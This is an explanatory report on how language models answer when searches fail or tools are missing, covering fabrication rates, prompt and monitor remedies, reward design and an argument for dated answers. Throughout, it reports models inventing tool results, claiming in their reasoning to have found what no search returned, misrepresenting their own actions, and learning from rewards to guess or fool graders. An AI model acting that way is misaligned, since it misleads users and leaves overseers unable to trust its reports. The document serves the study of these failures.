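Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 seldom abstained after a refusal. They answered from memory instead, and were often right. When told that the search had found nothing, Opus answered 45% of the questions correctly and 47% incorrectly. Sonnet answered 33% correctly and 40% incorrectly, and most of its other runs ended without an answer. Answers were scored by checking for set words, so some right answers may have been counted as wrong.

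Whether this is a fault depends on what the user needs. A correct answer from memory may satisfy someone who wants to know who wrote a song, but not someone who needs a source, especially if the model doesn't mention that the search failed. The experiment also left little room for caveats, since every reply had to end with an answer of a few words.

The extra sentence in the system prompt made Opus abstain more, but the added abstentions mostly replaced right answers. Its right answers fell from 41% to 26% of the questions, while its wrong ones fell only from 51% to 47%. Sonnet did better, losing three right answers and avoiding six wrong ones per hundred questions.

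However, these questions favour memory because they concern facts in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which both models had years of text to learn from. Suppose instead that the facts had a half-life of three months and the model's knowledge was 5.2 months old, as it would be for Opus 5.5 on 6 December. Only 30% of its right answers from memory would still be correct, so its success rate after a refusal would fall from 45% to about 13%.

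The case for the extra sentence would then be much stronger. Of the 16 right answers that Opus gave up, about 11 would be wrong. If it abstained on the same questions, the extra sentence would make it lose five right answers and avoid 15 wrong ones. An instruction could therefore be useful for questions about current facts even if it looks harmful in a test of settled ones.

### Instructions and checks

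Sethi and colleagues found a short addition to the prompt that nearly eliminated dishonest answers in their test. Before answering, the model had to write `retrieval_status: FAILED` if the tool had not returned a usable value, and `retrieval_status: OK` otherwise. With the company-style prompt, dishonest answers fell from 97 of 688 (14.10%) to 6 of 688 (0.87%).

Other instructions to check the tool's response helped less. When the researchers added one without giving the model a way to declare failure, 6.54% of the answers were still dishonest. When they replaced the instruction about relying on the tool with a checking instruction, 4.51% were dishonest.

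The researchers conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. This is plausible, since the line in effect signals a failure that would otherwise be silent, and after "FAILED" the model is much more likely to report honestly than to invent a balance.

However, the test has a large gap because every tool response in it was unusable. A model that always wrote "FAILED" and declined would have scored perfectly, and the test can't show how many good answers the instruction would prevent when the tool works. The instruction also listed most of the faults in the test, such as empty results and redacted values, which may have helped the model spot them. The researchers tried the instruction only on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

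None of the nine widely used agent-building frameworks the researchers examined specified what a model should do when a tool fails. Adding the status line to the prompts of three frameworks reduced dishonest answers from 28.3% to 6.1% for CrewAI, from 13.4% to 3.6% for LlamaIndex, and from 12.1% to 5.8% for smolagents.

Other software can also check for the line. Of the answers that omitted it, 46–49% were fabrications, so a developer could block any answer without the line or have the model try again.

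A more general instruction had a smaller effect. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, which reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs. The instruction reduced fabrication from 15% to 6% when the system denied permission to read a file, but when the agents received partial data, the rate was 40% with the instruction and 38% without it. An agent that hasn't detected that half the rows are missing has no reason to apply the instruction.

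Reasoning before each action seems to help agents notice failures. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, the agents completed just as many tasks correctly but fabricated in 25.6% of runs. When agents received only partial data, removing it raised the fabrication rate from 38% to 52%.

The same researchers also built a monitor to check the agents' work. Ordinary code tests whether the main figures in an answer appear anywhere in the tools' output, and recalculates simple totals. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, looks for problems such as an agent repeating a call that can't succeed or answering a different question. If a check fails, the agent gets a chance to correct its answer.

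The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Using code for the main checks was important, because an earlier version that asked a model whether each answer was fabricated rejected right answers almost as often as wrong ones.

But even the improved monitor reduced fabrication after partial data only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The language model starts checking only after an error appears, and partial data doesn't produce an error. The code can't help much either, because a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows that the agent received.

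### Why rewards for exact answers teach guessing

Search-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained with reinforcement learning to search. In the test by Chandradevan and colleagues, it almost never abstained. After a refusal that came with an explanation, it searched about five times per question instead of three, then still guessed.

In 72% of the runs in which it answered wrongly after refusals, the model also claimed in its reasoning to have found something that no search had returned. After four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had "found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius". That is true in *Hamlet*, but it didn't come from a search.

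The likely cause is the reward used in training. Search-R1 received a reward only when its answer exactly matched the reference answer. "Unknown" therefore scored the same as a wrong answer, while a guess had some chance of being right.

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at a question it can't look up. Eight end in "unknown" and two in guesses, one of which is right. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.1. A common training method makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the average for that question, and less likely if it is below. The correct guess is 0.9 above the average, and every other attempt, including the eight honest "unknown" answers, is 0.1 below it. Training therefore makes "unknown" less likely, and over thousands of questions the model can learn never to abstain.

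Under this reward, a model does better by guessing than by abstaining, even if its guesses are rarely right. Search-R1 was right on only about 5% of the questions after an explained refusal, but it would have received no reward for abstaining on all of them. The experiment doesn't prove that the reward caused the guessing, because it didn't include Qwen2.5 7B without the search training.

OpenAI describes a similar problem in its own models. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to sound confident or trick an imperfect grader, even when its reasoning shows doubt, because doing so successfully earns a high reward. Rewarding the model for admitting failure can counteract this, because guessing then has a higher expected reward only when the model is likely enough to be right.

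OpenAI trained GPT-5 on some tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In some of these tasks, the trainers disabled tools such as web browsing or made them return error codes. In others, they removed something the user had asked about, such as an image. Some coding tasks needed network access that the model didn't have.

The next table compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with the older model o3. The deception rate is the share of responses that misrepresented what the model had done or how it had reasoned.

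| Test | Deception rate, o3 | Deception rate, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Questions about a missing image | 0.87 | 0.09 |

These tests closely resemble the training tasks, so they may overstate how well the training works elsewhere. On AbstentionBench, a public set of flawed and unanswerable questions, GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. The models differ in many other ways, so the training on broken tools may not explain the whole improvement.

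The improvement probably carried over to real use to some extent. In typical ChatGPT conversations, an automated monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and about 2.1% of a nearly finished GPT-5's. These figures cover all kinds of deception, not just false claims about searches.

Newer models have kept improving on similar tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model is given a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the instructions against deception that it includes in its own products, so users of those products may see fewer of these failures.

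Anthropic has tested how its models respond when a tool or material is missing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results, describes 500 prompts that require a missing tool, such as one for reading files or querying a database, and 500 that refer to missing material, such as an attachment. The score is the share of responses in which the model didn't invent the missing item or its contents.

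| Model (April 2026) | Missing tool | Missing material |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% | 91.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 93.8% |

Even the better model therefore failed on about one in ten prompts that needed a tool it didn't have. A missing tool is slightly different from a failed search, but in both cases the model has to tell the user that it couldn't look something up.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights, reports a broader test. One AI model set up about 4,100 test sessions with Mythos 5.1, and another scored how Mythos 5.1 behaved. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less than previous Claude models did.

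When answering factual questions without search, however, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A model can evidently become more willing to guess even as it becomes more honest about its tools.

### Which remedies worked, and for which models

| Remedy | Worked for | Worked poorly or remains untested for |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool explains that it found nothing | Qwen3 8B and 32B; partly Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Search-R1 |
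| The same, with advice to answer "unknown" | Qwen3 8B and 32B, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Search-R1 |
| System prompt requires "unknown" without evidence | Claude Sonnet 5.5, modestly | Claude Opus 5.5, which lost mostly right answers |
| Model must state whether retrieval worked | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Other models, and tools that return good data |
| Monitor with checks in code | Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V4; a trade-off for Claude Haiku 4.5 | Partial data, for all four agents |
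| Reward for admitting failure | GPT-5, probably | Flawed questions, where the gain was smaller |

With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated in 6.9 fewer runs per hundred, but it also completed 5.7 fewer tasks correctly.

The right fix seems to depend on why a model answers after a failed search. The Qwen models mostly answered because the tool gave them passages to copy from, so they stopped answering when it no longer did. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered because they remembered something, and a message about the index doesn't change what they remember, so a developer has to specify in the system prompt when an answer from memory is acceptable. Search-R1 had learned to answer no matter what the tool returned, and changing that probably requires training with a different reward.

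## What an honest answer says when nothing current was found

On 6 December 2026, a user asks an assistant whether anyone has proved the Riemann hypothesis. The model's knowledge ends in June, when nobody had. It searches for the main obstacles to a proof and finds only pages from before June. It then searches twice for a verified proof and gets an error each time. Levent Alpöge's proof has been public for 16 days, but nothing the model found mentions it.

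The model could reply in at least five ways.

| Reply | What it implies | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "No, nobody has proved it." | The hypothesis is open today. | No |
| "I found no proof, so there is none." | The search would have found a proof if one existed. | Only the first half |
| "I can't answer that." | The model has nothing useful to offer. | No, because it knows how things stood in June |
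| "It's still open, though my information may be out of date." | The hypothesis is probably open today. | The claim is false and the warning is true |
| "Nobody had proved it as of June 2026. I couldn't check anything newer, because one search failed and the other found only older pages. AI has been solving old problems quickly, so this may have changed. Recent mathematics news would tell you." | The answer for June is reliable, and today's is unknown. | Yes |

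The second reply is worse than the first, although half of it is true. Neither an error nor a page from before June is evidence of what has happened since then. The reply presents a failed search as a check, so the user has less reason to look further.

The bare refusal makes no false claim about mathematics, but it gives the user no useful information. "I don't know whether anyone has proved it since June" would be just as cautious and more informative.

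Adding a vague caveat leaves the answer's main claim false, though it is tempting because it sounds modest. The user still can't tell whether the information is two weeks or two years old, and doesn't learn that the assistant tried to check and failed.

The dated answer avoids these problems by giving what the assistant searched, what was true in June, why that may have changed and where to look. Without the reason for a possible change, someone who knows that the problem had been open since 1859 would assume that another five months made no difference. A user who asked in passing may prefer a shorter version, such as "Nobody had as of June 2026, but I couldn't check for anything newer."

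### The argument for a dated answer

The argument has five premises:

1. The model knows well what was true in June.
2. It has no good evidence about the months since then.
3. It should not state anything more firmly than its evidence allows.
4. What was true in June is still useful to the user.
5. A user who knows the date of the information can allow for later changes.

The first three rule out the flat "no", and the last two rule out the refusal. The model should therefore give the June answer with its date and say that it found nothing newer.

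The argument relies on the difference between "open as of June 2026" and "open now". The first is true with probability k, the chance that the model had the fact right at its cutoff. The second is true with probability k × S, where S is the chance that nothing has changed since. S falls every month but k stays the same, so a correct statement about June 2026 will still be correct in 2030.

The earlier estimates of these two chances were 0.80 and 0.24 for the strongest public AI model, and 0.99 and 0.987 for the Riemann hypothesis. The second estimate for the Riemann hypothesis was too high, although the two numbers are so close that the distinction looks pedantic.

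Premise 2 depends on what the search returned. If the search had found Anthropic's August post, the model should have dated its answer to August. A model should date its answer to the latest date for which it has good evidence, which may be later than its training cutoff.

People are most likely to dispute premises 4 and 5, and how much these premises matter depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

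### How sure a model should be before it answers

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, L is 1 and the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. If wrong answers do no harm, any guess is worth making.

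Under the same rule, a statement is worth making as long as L is no higher than p / (1 − p). The next table applies this limit to statements the assistant might make on 6 December.

| Statement | Chance that it is true | Worth making if L is below |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 | 0.99 | 99 |
| Nobody had proved it as of June 2026 | 0.99 | 99 |
| Nobody has proved it now, if the chance of a proof since June was 0.3% | 0.987 | 76 |
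| Nobody has proved it now, if that chance was 5% | 0.94 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 was the strongest public model in June | 0.80 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 is the strongest public model now | 0.24 | 0.3 |

L might be 50 for a mathematician deciding whether to spend a year on the hypothesis. If there were a 5% chance that someone had proved it since June, the model could still say that it was open in June, but not that it is open now.

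The threshold doesn't settle when to include a date, because a date has a small cost too. It makes the answer longer and leaves the user with something to check. Suppose that this takes c points off an answer that still holds. Suppose also that an outdated answer scores 0 if it carries its date, because the user has had fair warning, but costs L if it doesn't. The date then saves L points with probability 1 − S and costs c points with probability S, so it is worth including when

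(1 − S) / S > c / L

With c at 0.05 and L at 3, the date is worth including if the answer has more than about a 1.6% chance of having changed. The name of the strongest model, with a 70% chance of having changed, clearly needs a date, while the year 1859 doesn't. The answer about the Riemann hypothesis needs one if the chance of a proof since June was 5%, but not if it was 0.3%. For the mathematician, whose L is 50, even a 0.3% chance is enough to make the date worth including.

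The values of c and L are guesses, and a model would have to guess them too. But the formula shows why a model can reasonably include a date with one fact and not with another, even when it is 99% sure that it learned both correctly.

### Why models guess when they shouldn't

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make things up because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

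Part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could use to work them out. By their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only that stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Most tests also encourage guessing, in the same way as the reward used to train Search-R1. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which sets L at 0. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they checked worked this way. Only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even there an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with made-up details. Developers who want their models to rank high therefore have a reason to train them to guess.

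Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that these tests still reward a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

They propose stating a threshold t in each test question, deducting t / (1 − t) points for a mistake and giving 0 for "I don't know". This is the same rule as before, solved for L. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and 0.9 means a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the instructions because people will never agree on a single right penalty, but a model can adapt to any stated penalty.

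Tests that grade answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" are poorly suited to dated answers. If the reference answer is "yes", a grader would probably mark "Nobody had proved it as of June 2026" as wrong, although it is true. Kalai and colleagues accept that other outcomes are possible, and they mention hedging as another way to signal doubt. But training a model on their improved tests might still teach it to abstain where a dated answer would be more useful.

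Models don't apply thresholds precisely either. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured how Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, chose between answering and abstaining on 1,000 questions. When given no threshold, the model tended to abstain only when its confidence was below 38.6%. That is the right threshold if a wrong answer does about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good, which would suit a quiz better than a medical question.

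When the researchers gave Gemma a threshold, it abstained more as the threshold rose, but it gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point increase in confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold, so if a developer raised the threshold by 10 points, Gemma's confidence would have to rise by about 15 points for it to answer as often as before. An instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" has an effect, but a developer can't assume that the model will apply exactly that standard.

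Training can also change how readily a model declines to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that gave models some reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and maintaining performance.

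*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a more flexible approach. The model gives a confidence p with each answer, and the system withholds the answer if p is below the user's threshold. One version of the reward is

R = v − (p − v)²

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term makes it best for the model to report its true confidence. Suppose it is right 70% of the time on some kind of question. If it reports 0.7, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports complete certainty, the average penalty is 0.30. The same model could then serve a quiz player with a threshold of 50% and a nurse with one of 99%.

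If the reference answers are fixed, this training has the same weakness as the search training described earlier. It teaches a model to estimate k but not S. A model could therefore be perfectly calibrated on questions about June and still be confidently wrong in December.

### How often models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), comes close to applying the threshold. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software. The models can't search, so they are in a similar position to a model whose search has failed. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident and told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

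The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This sets L at 1, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. The test also reports a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't answer fully and correctly. A rate of 80% therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the model's answers are false.

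The next table gives some results from 2025. The scores for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.1, are derived from the other published figures.

| Model (2025) | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |

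GPT-5 had more knowledge than Claude Opus 4.1 but scored much lower because it guessed so often. Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed least of the four but still gave more wrong answers than right ones, because it had so little knowledge. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate even when most of the answers it gives are wrong. A model that abstained on every question would have had a hallucination rate of 0% and a score of 0, enough to place fourth out of the 36 models in 2025. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

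Hallucination rates now vary widely between models. In Artificial Analysis's rankings for a revised version of the test, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. When Gemini 4 Argon doesn't get a question right, it almost always declines or gives a partly right answer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of questions answered correctly didn't fall, so a model can evidently learn to guess less without losing accuracy.

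These rates help predict what a model will do when it has no answer in memory, but they are less useful for predicting outdated answers. When Jackson and colleagues published the test, fewer than 2% of its questions depended on information that first appeared in 2025, so nearly all were about facts the models could have learned. Even a model that never guesses could answer "no" to the Riemann question without any sign of doubt.

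### Four objections to dated answers

Readers may drop the date when they repeat an answer, so a user who reads "nobody had proved it as of June 2026" may tell a colleague that nobody has proved it. Wording can help a little. "Nobody had proved it by June 2026, and I couldn't find out what has happened since" is harder to shorten into a false statement than "The hypothesis is unproved (as of June 2026)", which can become false if someone leaves out the part in brackets.

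A reader who drops the date is no worse off than one who got the flat "no", so the objection is not a reason to prefer the flat answer. It is a reason to abstain when an undated answer would be worse than none, as it might be for a medicine dose.

A model can also misdate its knowledge, giving June 2026 as the cutoff for a subject when most of its training text on that subject is two years older. If a company changed its chief executive in 2025, the model might name the old one "as of June 2026", a false claim that the precise date makes more convincing. Developers can state the official cutoff in the system prompt, but that doesn't reveal the effective cutoff for each subject.

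This is a serious problem for facts that change often, because a one-year error can halve the chance that such a fact still holds, as in the earlier half-life example. A cautious model could write "the latest information I have, which may be from before June 2026", which is less precise but claims less about the model's own memory. The exact date hardly matters for the Riemann hypothesis, because the answer was the same in 2024 and in June 2026.

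Another objection is that people ignore warnings they see all the time. A warning on every answer also carries no information, because it is as likely to appear on a current answer as on an outdated one. A date is therefore useful as a warning only if most answers don't have one. For example, if a model adds a date to 90% of its outdated answers and 10% of its current ones, then by Bayes' rule, seeing a date multiplies the odds that the answer is outdated by nine.

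Users also seem to dislike needless warnings. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and other phrasing that interrupts a conversation, in response to user feedback. OpenAI gives no figures, so it is unclear which caveats people objected to. The update could have removed some useful warnings along with the useless ones. The formula for adding a date is one way to separate them, since it depends on how likely the answer is to have changed and how much harm an outdated answer would do.

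Finally, some decisions need a current fact or none at all. A voter who asks for the deadline to request a postal ballot can't do much with the deadline from 2024. With the same scoring as before, a dated answer is better than abstaining only if

k × S × (1 − c) > (1 − k) × L

Suppose the model is 95% sure of the 2024 deadline, and there is a 10% chance this year's is the same. With c at 0.05, the left side is about 0.09 and the right side is 0.05 × L, so the old date is worth giving only if L is below 1.8. Missing a vote is surely a bigger loss than that. The model should leave out the old date, say it couldn't find this year's deadline, and refer the voter to the county election office.

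That is still much better than a bare refusal, because it gives the real reason and a way to get the answer. Those parts of a dated answer remain useful when the remembered fact is not.

The formula slightly undervalues dated answers in other cases, because it assigns no value to an outdated fact. A user who learns that Claude Fable 5 was the strongest model in June can at least search for what replaced it.

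### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish instructions that cover outdated knowledge. Anthropic's are in the system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which applies when web search is off. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has a section on expressing uncertainty. The next table compares the two.

| Situation | Anthropic (September 2026) | OpenAI (October 2025) |
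|---|---|---|
| The answer may be out of date | Give the latest information from before the cutoff, warn that it may be outdated and point to web search | Use tools to check where appropriate, and otherwise qualify the answer |
| The model has no basis for an answer | Say that it doesn't know | Say "I don't know" or something similar |
| When to mention the problem | Wherever the knowledge could be superseded, but mention the cutoff only when relevant | When doing so would or should affect what the user does |
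| How to word it | Briefly | In everyday language, without percentages unless someone asks for them |

OpenAI's test for when to mention uncertainty is more useful than Anthropic's. It takes into account how unsure the model is and how much harm a wrong answer could do, which are also the main inputs to the threshold. Anthropic's instructions are more specific about old knowledge, but they leave the model to work out when the cutoff is relevant.

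OpenAI also gives an example about the population of Paraguay. A good answer comes from a search and starts with "As of January 8, 2025". A bad one says the population is "currently" the 2022 census figure. That figure would be a good answer if it were presented as the population in 2022.

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose these are given invented scores of 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3. A model should then abstain when it is less than about 56% sure, hedge between 56% and 91%, and answer plainly above that.

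OpenAI's ranking has no obvious place for an answer that is right about an earlier date. "It's still open, though my information may be out of date" is a hedged wrong answer, which ranks below no answer. "Nobody had proved it as of June 2026" is true and arguably belongs with the hedged right answers, which rank above no answer, even though it gives nearly the same information as the first reply.

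OpenAI wants its models to be open about what they did as well as what they know, and it counts deliberately leaving out something that would change the user's understanding as a kind of lie. A reply that hid the two errors would probably break that rule. Anthropic advises pointing the user to web search, but when a search has just failed, it would be more helpful to name a specific source or suggest trying again in an hour.

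Developers who build on OpenAI's models can change some of this behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that hints in the context can override some defaults, while only explicit instructions can override others, such as truthfulness. Expressing uncertainty is in the first group, so if a developer asks for one-word answers, the model can leave out its caveats. It still shouldn't state something false, so the best one-word answer to the Riemann question after a failed search would be "Unknown".

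OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do, so it is weak evidence of how they behave. OpenAI says its 18 August 2026 update to the spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

### When the user reports something newer

Suppose the user had instead written, "I read that someone proved the Riemann hypothesis last month," and this was true. The problem was still open in the model's training data, and its search has failed. Contradicting the user would be a mistake, but the model's only basis for agreeing is the user's claim.

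Anthropic tells Claude not to confirm or deny claims about events after June 2026 that it can't verify without search. If a user asks about a reported proof and the search fails, a good reply would be: "Nobody had proved it as of June 2026, when my information ends, and my search failed, so I can't tell you whether the report is right."

Suppose such a remark is as strong evidence as the unknown author's announcement in the earlier example, which raised the chance of a proof from 1.3% to 12%. If the chance was 6% before the remark, it is now 39%, and neither figure justifies answering yes or no.

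For other claims, the rule is stricter than it needs to be. If a user says that Anthropic has replaced Claude Fable 5, the model can't confirm it, but it can add that a replacement by December wouldn't be surprising. Some claims don't need a search. If a user says that someone found the largest prime number in October, the model can deny it, because Euclid proved there is no largest prime.

Under OpenAI's rule on flattery, the facts in an answer shouldn't change just because the user has stated an opinion. But a user can also supply evidence. "I'm sure someone has proved it by now" should have little effect on the model's answer. A message that names Alpöge, gives the date and mentions a certificate from the Lean community contains details the model can search for when the search tool works again.

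The hardest case is a question that assumes the event happened, such as "What was the key idea in Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis?" If its search fails, a model with a June 2026 cutoff can't distinguish a false premise from one that has become true since then. A model trained to correct false premises may insist that no such proof exists, while one trained to be helpful may invent a key idea. Neither answer has any basis. The model can reply that its information, which ends in June 2026, includes no such proof, that it couldn't check for a later one, and that it therefore can't describe its key idea.
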